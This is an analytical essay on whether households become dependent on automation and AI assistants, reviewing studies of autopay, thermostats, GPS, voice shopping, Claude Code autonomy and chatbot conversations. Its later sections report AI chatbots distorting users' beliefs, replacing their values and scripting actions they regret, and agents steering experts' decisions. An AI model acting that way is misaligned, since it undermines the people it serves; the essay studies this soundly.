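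Command counts also miss automations that run silently. Someone who asks for the porch light every evening gives 365 commands a year. If they instead ask once for it to come on at sunset every day, the log records only one command, even though they have delegated more. A learning thermostat can run for years without a spoken command.

Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, told Tom's Guide that people now create most routines by voice. His wife has made many, but "wouldn't even know to tell you that they're routines", because to her they are just things she has told Alexa to do. If a survey asked her how many automations she had, she might well say none. As more people set up routines this way, a household may give fewer commands because it has delegated more.

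Counting how often routines run would not measure how much people rely on them. A routine that turns on a lamp in an empty spare room every evening would be counted each time, even though nobody would miss it if it failed.

People can also depend on a device they rarely use. For example, someone may seldom open a smart lock's app but have given away the spare key. It would have been useful to ask the 24 limited users in Trajkova and Martin-Hammond's focus groups what they would do without their speakers.

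Long gaps in use are better evidence about dependence than the number of commands. A household that often leaves its speaker unused for weeks can evidently manage without it, at least for the tasks it normally asks the speaker to do. The average family in Garg and Sengupta's study had 15 weeks when it didn't use its speaker, which is fairly good evidence that these families did not depend much on voice commands. But people took these breaks when it suited them, sometimes because they were away from home, and they might have coped less well if the speaker had failed on a school morning. Any automations they had set up could also have kept running during the breaks.

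### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could recruit households without an assistant, give one to a random half, and promise the rest one after a year. They would follow every household, including any that stopped using the assistant, and record automatic actions and manual corrections as well as commands. At the end of the year, they would switch the assistant off for a week in the homes that had one, without telling people exactly when. During that week, they would measure the same outcomes in both groups, such as missed appointments, time spent on chores and how often people asked someone else for help.

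The households still waiting for an assistant would show how people who have never had one manage at that time of year. If the households that lost their assistant did much worse than this, they would have become dependent on it.

The study would need to be much larger than the ones that used logs. Suppose the researchers compare the share of households that miss something important during the week. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of households needed in each group is roughly

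n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups. If 10% of the waiting households and 20% of the others missed something, about 200 households per group would be enough. If dependence affected only a minority, the shares might be 10% and 15%, and each group would need about 680. Purao and colleagues had seven households, and Garg and Sengupta had 18 families.

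Disabled residents who rely on a speaker to call for help would be hard to include in a study that switches speakers off. Researchers could not responsibly do that without providing a substitute, which would hide the dependence they were trying to measure. They could still ask these residents what they would do without the speaker and check whether those alternatives were available.

Amazon could answer part of the question without an experiment like this, because it knows when it upgraded each customer and how much they used Alexa before and after. If it upgraded some Prime members earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how they used their speakers, it could compare the two groups until the later one was upgraded, including customers who went back to the old version. That would show whether Alexa+ itself increases use and whether the increase lasts. Amazon would still have to switch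 something off to find out who could manage without it.

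## Does automating a task make people stop noticing it or forget how to do it?

Someone who pays the electricity bill automatically may stop looking at it but could start again tomorrow, while someone who has let an assistant plan every meal for three years may need weeks to get good at meal planning again. Inattention alone can waste a household's money for years. Each task people delegate makes delegating the next more attractive, but this leads to dependence only if they also lose skill.

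Economists have used records of bills, subscriptions and thermostats to study attention in real homes. The research on skill described below covers navigation, mathematics, reading and programming, so applying it to cooking or heating takes some guesswork.

### Automatic bill payment

Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether people use more electricity once they no longer have to look at the bill. He had more than 14 million monthly household records from 1994 to 2010 from a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, according to Duke University's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015). He compared the change in electricity use when households enrolled in automatic payment with the change among households that did not enrol.

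Enrolment raised household electricity use by 4.0%, and business use by up to 8.1%. Low-income customers who joined a scheme that spread their costs evenly over the year used 6.7% more. The scheme was meant to help them, but it also hid which months their electricity cost the most.

The figures Duke University quotes imply that a typical American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so 4% is about 420. At 15 cents each, that costs $63 a year, or about $5 a month. The household gets something for the money, such as a cooler bedroom in August, but it would probably have used less electricity if it had been watching the price.

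The main weakness of this evidence is that people chose when to enrol. A couple with a new baby might set up automatic payment to save time and also start running the washing machine every day. Comparing them with households that didn't enrol would not separate the effect of automatic payment from the effect of having a baby.

Lott (2017), in *The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation*, found a similar pattern for water in the Reno area of Nevada. Use rose by 2 to 3% after households enrolled in automatic payment and by 1% after they switched to paperless bills. The increase was about the same in cheap and expensive homes, which Lott takes as a sign of inattention rather than rising incomes. Other changes in the household, such as a new baby, could still explain the increase.

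The drought results are more persuasive. When the utility asked customers to cut back voluntarily, those on automatic payment used a further 6% more than other customers. People who never open the bill could easily miss such a request, though they may also have been less inclined to save water anyway.

### Subscriptions and replaced bank cards

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses bank card replacements to get round the problem that people choose when to reconsider a subscription. When a card expires or goes missing, its replacement has new details, and a subscription usually stops unless the customer enters them. In other months, the subscription continues if the customer does nothing. The study followed about 635,000 American subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers.

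The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Replacing the card therefore led roughly 12 in every 100 original subscribers to leave who would otherwise have stayed at least a while longer. Grocery spending from the same accounts returned to its old level, so people had probably not just moved their spending to another card.

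The researchers used these figures to estimate how often subscribers actively decide whether to stay. They estimated an average chance of 18% a month, or one decision every five or six months. For the service whose customers paid the least attention, it was about one decision every 22 months. They estimated that inattention raised the services' revenue by 87% on average.

The same pattern could arise if people notice every charge but find cancelling too much trouble. Einav and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, though they think inattention matters more. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their spending on subscriptions, and the average person spent more than three times their first guess.

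A card replacement is also a rough test of whether people miss a service when it stops. Only about 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more returned during the study period. That figure covers all cancellations, including late ones that left little time to return. Even so, most of these people seem to have been wasting money on something they could easily do without, which is a different problem from dependence.

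### Thermostats that people kept adjusting

Smart thermostats record every adjustment, so their records can show more directly whether people stop noticing an automated task. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in California. The researchers offered a random group free installation of an early Honeywell smart thermostat, while the rest kept their old ones. They then analysed 18 months of energy records.

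Engineers had predicted that smart thermostats would save 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas in homes like these. In the experiments, the thermostats cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.7%, and neither change was statistically significant. The gas result is hard to reconcile with a 4% saving. The electricity result is less conclusive. Its margin of error runs from a saving of nearly 4% to an increase of nearly 4%, so the predicted 1.3% saving is still possible.

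The owners paid attention to their thermostats. At least half programmed a temperature on the day of installation, and the average schedule was sensible, at about 18°C for heating and 26°C for cooling. But they overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

Brandon and colleagues think this explains most of the gap between the engineers' predictions and what happened. Households that programmed their thermostats more than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group, which is much closer to what manufacturers advertise. These households may have been keener to save energy, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that better programming would help everyone.

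The owners in these experiments intervened almost every day, which is evidence against the idea that automation makes people forget about their heating. But the households still saved nothing, which suggests that paying attention isn't enough when people can feel a cold room right away but can't feel what an extra degree costs.

The overrides were a mistake only if the owners cared more about saving energy than about comfort. The phone app let them turn up the heating without getting out of bed, and a warm bedroom may be worth the money. The records of adjustments cover only homes with the new thermostats, so they can't show whether people thought about the heating more or less than before.

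### Thermostats that people left alone

Automation worked better in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at certain times of day. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied a feature of Ecobee thermostats that responds to these prices. On summer weekdays it can cool the house in advance, then let it get slightly warmer between 11 am and 5 pm, when electricity costs most.

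In August 2019, Ecobee prompted the owners of 1,319 randomly chosen thermostats to switch the feature on, and sent nothing to the owners of another 814. About 80% of those prompted signed up for the wider package of energy-saving features, but only 38% of these answered the one extra setup question, about their electricity tariff, that this feature needed to work. As a result, only about 30% of the prompted group ended up with it working, even though it needed very little attention once it was running.

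In households that used the feature because of the prompt, air conditioning ran 7.3 fewer minutes per peak hour, a reduction of 88%. Their thermostat settings rose by less than 1°C on average. They saved between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day, or about $13 to $17 over 60 summer weekdays. With so little money at stake, ignoring the feature is broadly consistent with the theory of rational inattention.

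Owners could override the feature for an afternoon but seldom did so. When they did, most of the saving disappeared. By late January, 72% of households still had their original strength setting, and only 7% had turned the feature off after setting it up. Of the 318 households that changed the setting, 45% made it stronger.

People may leave a setting alone because they are content or because they have forgotten it exists. The overrides suggest that many were content. In the hours before an override, the temperature in the house drifted further from what its occupants preferred, so people evidently noticed when they were uncomfortable and knew what to do about it.

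However, Ecobee's default probably mattered a lot. The feature's strength ran from 1 to 5 and started at 4, and the average stayed just below 4 throughout. This default was reasonably good for customers. If a company chose one that mainly benefited itself, the same inattention would keep it in place.

The two thermostat studies do not really contradict each other. The Ontario owners had used smart thermostats for at least a year and had agreed to share their data, so they were probably more comfortable with the technology. The feature also made a small change while many of them were out. In California, people had to save energy by sticking to their own schedules while they were at home and feeling cold.

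### Navigation skills and GPS

Navigation is probably the most familiar everyday skill that people have handed to a device. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 young people in Montreal who drove at least four days a week. The drivers estimated how much they had used GPS, then navigated virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

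The researchers compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of navigation. Nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant, and all nine linked heavier use or greater dependence to worse navigation. That is more than chance would usually produce, though the measures overlap. Most of the nine were between −0.2 and −0.3. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in how well drivers navigate, so GPS use would be a poor predictor of a person's navigation ability.

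Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back for an unplanned follow-up. Those who had used GPS more since the first tests had got worse on some of them. On one test the correlation was −0.68, which is large, but with only 13 people the margin of error ran from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true effect could be anything from very strong to barely noticeable.

It's also possible that people who are bad at navigating use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavier users did not rate their sense of direction as worse. But self-ratings were a poor guide to ability in this study. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned one maze faster, then did worse when the researchers rearranged its paths. The follow-up couldn't show whether GPS use was related to changes in self-rating, because the correlation could have been anywhere from −0.92 to 0.98.

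Later research has found the same basic pattern but has not settled the cause. *How is GPS used?* reviews several studies in which people who depended more on GPS were more anxious about finding their way and worse at learning the layout of new places. One proposed explanation is that they get too little practice, but people who are already anxious about finding their way may also be more likely to use GPS.

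In the follow-up, the 13 drivers had come to rely on GPS in more situations over the three years, but they did not report feeling more dependent on it. They may have been right, since reliance is not the same as dependence. But if people can increasingly rely on something without feeling any different, asking them how dependent they feel is unlikely to reveal much unexamined dependence.

### Learning with an AI assistant

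Experiments on AI assistance have an advantage over the GPS study because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required unfamiliar programming tools. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, or two grade points, and did not finish significantly faster. Some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. The group without it ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

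The researchers also watched recordings of everyone who used the assistant, and sorted them by how they had used it:

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then made sure they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
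| Started by themselves, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 31 minutes | 24% |

Handing over everything was the fastest approach, but people who stopped to understand the code took less than five minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. A cook could do the same by asking an assistant for a recipe, then asking why the onions go in first. The approach itself may not explain these differences, because people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked questions may have been more interested in learning. The groups were also small, averaging about four people each.

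Shen and Tamkin measured whether people learned something new, not whether they forgot something they already knew. Their result is therefore more relevant to a teenager who has never planned meals alone than to a parent who planned them for twenty years before getting an AI assistant.

What people can still do when the help stops also matters. Shen and Tamkin review a study by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants could do more technical work with AI, but they lost that extra ability when they lost access to the AI. If they could still do as much as before they had used it, they had lost a benefit but had not become dependent.

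The randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* come closer to showing dependence. They had 1,222 participants and covered several kinds of task, including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After using AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. The researchers suggest that people who get quick answers come to expect them, so they get less experience of working through a problem.

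If that carries over to the home, it could also affect tasks people haven't delegated. A person who is used to immediate answers might give up sooner on a boiler that won't light, even if they have never used an assistant for that. But this is speculation, since none of these experiments tested household tasks. They also don't show how long it takes to relearn a skill. If someone could relearn meal planning in two weeks, losing the skill would be a nuisance, and they might reasonably decide that three years without planning meals had been worth it.

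### When one person knows how the house works

In many homes, most residents never learned how the system works, so they have no skill to forget. Someone has to connect new devices, remember passwords, install updates and find out why a light comes on at the wrong time. As with other housework, people tend not to notice this work until nobody does it. Tolmie and colleagues called this sort of work "digital housekeeping" in a 2007 study of home networks.

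Koshy and colleagues (2021), in *"We Just Use What They Give Us"*, contrast passenger users with the "pilot" users who install and manage smart devices. The gap in what they know can grow without anyone intending it. The pilot fixes the first problem because they set up the device, and what they learn makes them the sensible person to fix the next one. After a few years, the pilot may know a great deal about the house, while everyone else is used to asking the pilot for help.

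This is much like the programming experiment, in which people learned by dealing with errors. A passenger user meets the errors but hands them to someone else. The pilot can also become less attentive over time and forget rules they wrote two winters ago, and then nobody in the house knows why, for example, the heating comes on at four.

The pilots are often men, as they were in nearly all the early Nest households that Yang and Newman studied. Those households bought the thermostat before most people had heard of it, so the pattern may be weaker now. Running the heating app gives a person more power over the rest of the family than older kinds of housework such as laundry, because that person can decide how warm everyone is, sometimes from another city.

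The Ontario study shows how automation could cause discomfort for people who did not agree to it. Ecobee sent its prompts by email and through its phone app, so whoever managed the account probably decided whether to accept. But the discomfort was concentrated in the third of households where someone was usually home during the day, and the person sitting in a warm living room at 3 pm may not have been the one who accepted. Blonz and colleagues measured each home as a whole, so they could not tell how often this happened.

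Passenger users did not choose the system they depend on, and may never have compared it with the old one. When asked what they would do if it stopped working, many could only say that they would ask their partner. They might not know that the thermostat still has a dial or that the lock came with a key. A survey of account holders alone would miss these users.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

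Clearer bills can lead people to use less water. Before 2015, the Reno area had two water utilities, and both charged more per gallon once a household passed a certain level of use. Only one explained this on its bills. After they merged, all customers got the explanation, and Lott found that customers seeing it for the first time cut their water use by more than 3% on average.

This roughly matches the increase that Lott attributes to automatic payment, but the two may not cancel out, because people who never open the bill won't see the explanation. Lott's theory also predicts that better information may lead people who use little water to use more, once they realise that the higher price doesn't apply to them. They would still be better off from their own point of view.

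Reminders can also wear off. In a randomised experiment, Lott, Brent and colleagues sent some households letters comparing their water use with their neighbours' and sent others letters about how much money they could save. The water savings from the neighbour comparisons faded faster and depended more on sending several letters. For a household with 40 automations, regular reminders to check them may therefore work better than a single reminder.

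Card replacements accidentally test a stronger intervention, because people must act to keep a service. The Danish competition authority found a similar effect in research that Einav and colleagues cite, where subscribers whose payments failed were 70% more likely to cancel.

Einav and colleagues estimate that companies would lose 45% of the extra revenue they get from inattention if they had to ask customers every six months whether they wanted to continue, and cancel the subscription of anyone who didn't answer. For every £100 that attentive customers would pay, inattentive ones now pay about £187, and the rule would reduce that to about £148. These figures come from a simulation that assumes companies would not change their prices in response.

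In a field experiment with a European newspaper, also cited in *Selling Subscriptions*, Miller and colleagues offered some people a subscription that renewed automatically and others one that ended by itself. Fewer people signed up for the automatic version, so at least some people expected to forget about it and turned it down for that reason.

A rule that cancels services by default would suit a streaming subscription better than a smart lock. Losing a forgotten film subscription does little harm, but someone who has forgotten that they pay for remote access to their front door may be locked out when it is cancelled. For services like smart locks, it would be safer to send the reminder and keep the service running if nobody replies, even though fewer people would then cancel services they don't need.

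Sexton proposed but did not test a milder remedy for bills, in which customers would have to open a message before paying with one click. This would keep most of the convenience, though people might soon learn to click without reading.

These reminders would all go to the account holder. A passenger user would probably learn more if the pilot went away for a weekend and kept their phone off.

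## Do small delegations lead to larger ones?

People can use the same smart speaker to set timers and to shop, so voice shopping is a fairly good test of whether trust in small tasks carries over to spending money. Hardly any early owners of Amazon's Echo speakers moved on from setting timers to buying things by voice, which suggests that it doesn't.

In August 2018 the news site The Information published figures leaked from Amazon. According to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018), people had used only 2% of about 50 million Alexa speakers, or about a million, to buy something from Amazon that year. Of those who tried it, 90% did not try again, which leaves roughly 100,000 speakers with more than one purchase. The trade news site Retail Dive (2018), quoting the same leak, reported that 20% of owners had asked Alexa about deals or deliveries. Amazon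 told Quartz it disagreed with the numbers but did not offer any others.

Surveys from the time gave much higher figures. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* cites one from 2018 in which more than 70% of smart speaker owners said they had bought something through their speaker in the past three months. Some may have bought from other shops, or counted adding milk to a list as buying it, but that doesn't seem enough to explain a gap between 2% and 70%. The leaked figure is probably closer to the truth for purchases from Amazon, because it came from company data rather than people's memories.

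In China, experience seems to have made people more cautious. Lan, Chen and Yan (2024), in *Use or Not*, interviewed 43 users of Tmall Genie, a smart speaker from the online retailer Alibaba. The users were willing to make purchases by voice that needed little thought, such as another pack of their usual tissues. After a while they tended to cut back or stop, because voice ordering took too long and they didn't trust it.

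The same speaker still led people to spend more. *The Effect of Voice AI on Digital Commerce* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2021) used 31 weeks of Alibaba's purchase records to match people who got a Genie with similar people who didn't, then compared how their spending changed. In the first four months, a Genie raised average weekly spending by 16.6%, so someone who used to spend £50 a week would spend about £58. The effect faded over time, though it lasted for repeat purchases by voice. Matching can't rule out every other explanation, since someone who has just moved house might buy a speaker and a lot of furniture in the same month.

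Owners also bought fewer familiar products and more unfamiliar ones on their computers. They may have used the speaker to reorder products they already knew and a computer to buy anything they wanted to look at first. If so, they spent more without trusting the speaker with harder choices.

There is less evidence about locks. Parks Associates found smart locks in about 11% of US internet households in mid-2025, when more than half had a smart speaker or display. Even if every home with a smart lock also had one of these devices, nearly four in five homes with a device had no smart lock. Cost and landlords explain some of this, but people clearly have not moved quickly from controlling lamps by voice to controlling locks.

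### Three routes from timers to bank cards

A household could go from setting timers with a smart speaker to having an AI agent pay its bills in any of three ways. Years of reliable timers may have made the residents comfortable with handing over more. The company may have added shopping and payments to the voice assistant the family already used. Or someone may have adopted an agent for a separate reason, such as a pile of insurance forms, and would have done so even without ever owning a speaker.

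These routes roughly match the three views of household dependence. The habit view holds only if trust spreads from small tasks to larger ones. If products gain powers while people's trust stays the same, the supplier view looks stronger. If people adopt agents for reasons unrelated to their timers, the timers were harmless, regardless of whether the agents are.

An experiment could separate the routes. Suppose researchers recruit several thousand households without an assistant and give a random half of them one that handles only timers, lists and lights. After six months they give a random half of each group an assistant that can also buy things. Three months later, they count the households that have let an AI agent from any company spend their money. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

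| Earlier experience | Not given the shopping assistant | Given the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| Six months of timers, lists and lights | 6% | 15% |

In this example, 5% of households find an agent for their own reasons. Having a shopping assistant available adds four percentage points, even among households with no earlier experience. Six months of small tasks adds another six points when the assistant is available, though some of that increase could come from familiarity with the commands rather than trust. The same six months adds only one point among households that have to find an agent elsewhere, so in this case trust in one assistant hardly carries over to others.

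Companies' records could provide a rougher test. If people delegate larger tasks because an update lets the product do more, those delegations should jump when the update arrives, even among people who had hardly used the old version. If they do so because their trust has spread from small tasks to larger ones, the delegations should grow with each person's own experience, whenever that person started. Under this second explanation, a run of misheard timers should also make people less willing to let the assistant shop.

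### What Amazon's shopping figures show

More than 350 million shoppers used Alexa for Shopping in the 12 months to July 2026, according to Amazon's earnings call (Retail Dive, 2026). American customers who used it spent 40% more per order than those who did not. Compared with the million or so speakers in the 2018 leak, 350 million shoppers looks like an enormous growth in trust.

The two figures count different things. For most of those 12 months the product was Rufus, a shopping chatbot that Amazon replaced with Alexa for Shopping in May. The 350 million presumably includes anyone who typed one question about kettles into Amazon's app, as well as people who let the assistant buy things for them. In 2018, ten times as many people asked questions as delegated purchases.

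The 40% difference in spending doesn't show that the assistant caused anyone to spend more. Suppose some shoppers average $70 an order and others $40, with or without the assistant. If the bigger spenders make up 80% of the assistant's users and 20% of everyone else, its users would average $64 an order and everyone else $46, a 39% gap even though the assistant changed nobody's spending.

The type of purchase could have the same effect, because people have more reason to consult an assistant about a television than about toothpaste, and televisions cost more. Sun and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing how spending changed after people got a speaker, and Amazon could do the same with its own customers. Their 16.6% measures spending per week rather than per order, so it is not directly comparable with Amazon's 40%.

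Amazon's announcements are better evidence that the product can now do more. PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* reports that Alexa for Shopping combines Rufus with Alexa+ and can automate purchases through price alerts and Auto-Buy. *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that a free update in July expanded Alexa+'s payment options and its links to other companies' services. Amazon also upgraded many Prime members automatically, so a family that bought an Echo as a kitchen timer may now own one that can spend money, even though no one in the family chose that.

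A family that owns an Amazon assistant won't necessarily use it for large delegations. But before its first one, the family no longer has to choose a new product, learn new commands, or enter a card number and address, which Amazon already has.

Some automated purchases also delegate little. A shopper who tells an assistant to buy a particular coat once it costs less than £60 has chosen both the coat and the price, much like a resident who writes an if-then rule for the heating. Telling the assistant to find and buy a warm coat delegates much more, but the two would look the same in a count of automated purchases.

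### Families that already use agents

Axios' *AI moves into family life* summarises two magazine profiles of families that use AI for much more than timers. Jesse Genet, a former start-up chief executive with a blended family of seven children, uses a growing number of AI agents to shop for groceries, help run the children's homeschooling schedule and handle legal and financial paperwork.

Genet may well have had separate reasons for adopting agents. A family with seven children has a lot of paperwork to hand over, and someone who has run a company is used to delegating. Her trust may also have grown with each agent that worked. A profile can't show whether she would have adopted the later agents without the earlier successes.

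In the other family, a mother in Ohio confided in Alexa as it became more conversational. One of her teenage daughters talked regularly to ChatGPT, and the other briefly opened up to a mental health chatbot called Tomo. The mother's experience fits the pattern of someone confiding in a familiar product as it gains new abilities, but her daughters took up separate products.

Magazines pick unusual families to write about, so neither case shows how common this is. Axios also cites a hospital's survey in which 81% of parents had used AI to help with parenting tasks. That figure includes parents who only once asked a chatbot a question about bedtimes, so it is weak evidence of how many parents let an agent act for them.

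### Programmers who let an agent run

The best measurements of growing delegation come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

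Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted. The approval figures are shares of sessions and the interruption figures are shares of turns, so they can't be subtracted from each other.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Suppose a turn involves ten actions. A new user reviews each one before it happens and can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches, and steps in if something looks wrong. The experienced user's method may be better, since someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions can easily stop reading them.

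Users' reasons for interrupting give this some support. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions are the same for everyone, corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more corrections even if they paid no more attention. The averages also don't show whether the people who switched off approvals are the ones who interrupt.

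The agent does some of the supervising too. It stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. A grocery agent that asks before replacing an out-of-stock brand would do the same. This works only if the agent recognises which choices its user would care about.

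Whether anyone's trust grew is less clear. The analysis of approvals covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These were unusually heavy users, and they may have been unusually trusting from the start. In a group of 100 new users, 20 might always let the agent run freely and 80 might never do so. If 8 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 are still using it at 750 sessions, the share who let it run freely has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind.

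The default setting also matters. New users had to approve each action unless they changed it, and some may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken time to find the setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans have skipped those prompts by default since August 2026, so figures from after that change would partly reflect the company's choice.

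The February analysis also found that the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that more capable models were not the only cause. Users may have learned to trust the agent with more ambitious work, though Anthropic was also improving the software around the model throughout this period. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

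This is fairly good evidence that trust can grow within one kind of work. But going from a short programming task to a long one is a smaller step than going from letting an AI set timers to giving it a bank card, because the programmer can judge both programming tasks in the same way.

### How households differ from programmers

Programmers can run software to see whether it works. Anthropic points out that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take significant effort. Many tasks a household might delegate are also hard to check. If an AI chooses a plumber, for example, it is hard to know whether another would have charged less.

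Mistakes are also easier to undo in software, where programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work. A family can return a coat, but it can't take back a message to the children's school or be sure of recovering a payment to the wrong person. Households often can't test an agent's work and can only review a draft before the agent acts, which removes much of the convenience.

Programmers also spend far more time with their agents. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions. They are at work and have a reason to watch what the agent does. A parent who gives an agent the grocery order usually wants to stop thinking about groceries. The parent might therefore switch off approvals, as programmers do, without starting to interrupt the agent more often.

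Passenger users have even less chance to interrupt an agent. A programmer who lets an agent run freely will probably have to fix whatever it breaks, but in a home, one person may approve the agent and someone else may discover that it has cancelled the wrong appointment.

Even experts who can check an agent's work may let it make their decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time.

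If each decision had two options and the agent had no influence, the analysts would have matched its choice about half the time by chance. They matched it 86% of the time, which on that assumption is what we would see if the agent settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with it on half of those. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the questions had more than one reasonable answer. But people who are quick to interrupt an agent when it makes an error can still let it choose for them when several options look fine.

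Shopping involves many choices that may matter little to a household but matter a great deal to sellers. If an agent must pick one of three decent grocers, the family may not care which it picks, but a company could make money by charging the grocers to be picked first. A household could lose very little on each order while handing over most of its choices about where to shop.

### Personal decisions

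*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of people handing personal decisions to a chatbot, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Conversations seldom reveal any of this directly, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead to disempowerment.

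They divided it into three types, all of which can arise when someone asks about a difficult partner. If the chatbot agrees without question that the partner is manipulative, it may distort the person's view of reality. If it tells the person to put protecting themselves above talking things through, it may replace their values with its own. If it writes an angry message that they send unchanged, it may lead them to act in a way they later regret.

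An AI model rated each conversation, and more than 95% of its ratings in a test were within one level of a human's. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

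Severe cases are rare in all three rows. Handing over actions is the least common type at the severe level but the most common at the other two. A case counted as severe if the person outsourced many decisions across different parts of life, and as moderate if they regularly delegated a few significant ones. Help with low-stakes tasks didn't count, so the study provides no evidence about timers and shopping lists.

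The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. The detailed evidence about growing delegation comes from programming, where Sharma and colleagues found this problem least often.

They also looked for people who relied on Claude to get through the day. Severe cases made up about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some users asked about decisions as small as whether to shower or eat first. But in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. For these people, handing over small decisions may have been a result of their troubles rather than the start of them.

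Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge it for themselves or act on their values. As an example of a loss that doesn't count, they describe someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person could still depend on GPS, and a household could likewise depend heavily on its devices without appearing in these figures.

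In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when people appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, and they often regretted it. "It wasn't me," some wrote after sending messages Claude had drafted. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings.

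This fits the LessWrong writer's suspicion that what people approve of in the moment can differ from what serves their long-term interests. The evidence is limited, because few users rate conversations and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. The researchers also tested one of the models that companies use during training to predict people's preferences. On 360 invented conversations, it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

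The study's evidence that delegation escalates is mixed. Within a conversation, people who handed over actions mostly kept asking for the next instruction and did not hand over steadily bigger decisions. Distorted beliefs escalated more often. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people had changed, different people were giving ratings, or new models had contributed. They analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone who asked for recipes later asked for break-up messages.

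In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did follow individuals, analysing 140,000 messages from the chat histories of 52 volunteers. They looked for requests that treated the chatbot as an authority on subjective personal questions. Asking whether to quit a job would count, but asking how to start thinking about it would not. Requests for a verdict or decision became more common over time among the volunteers' personal questions.

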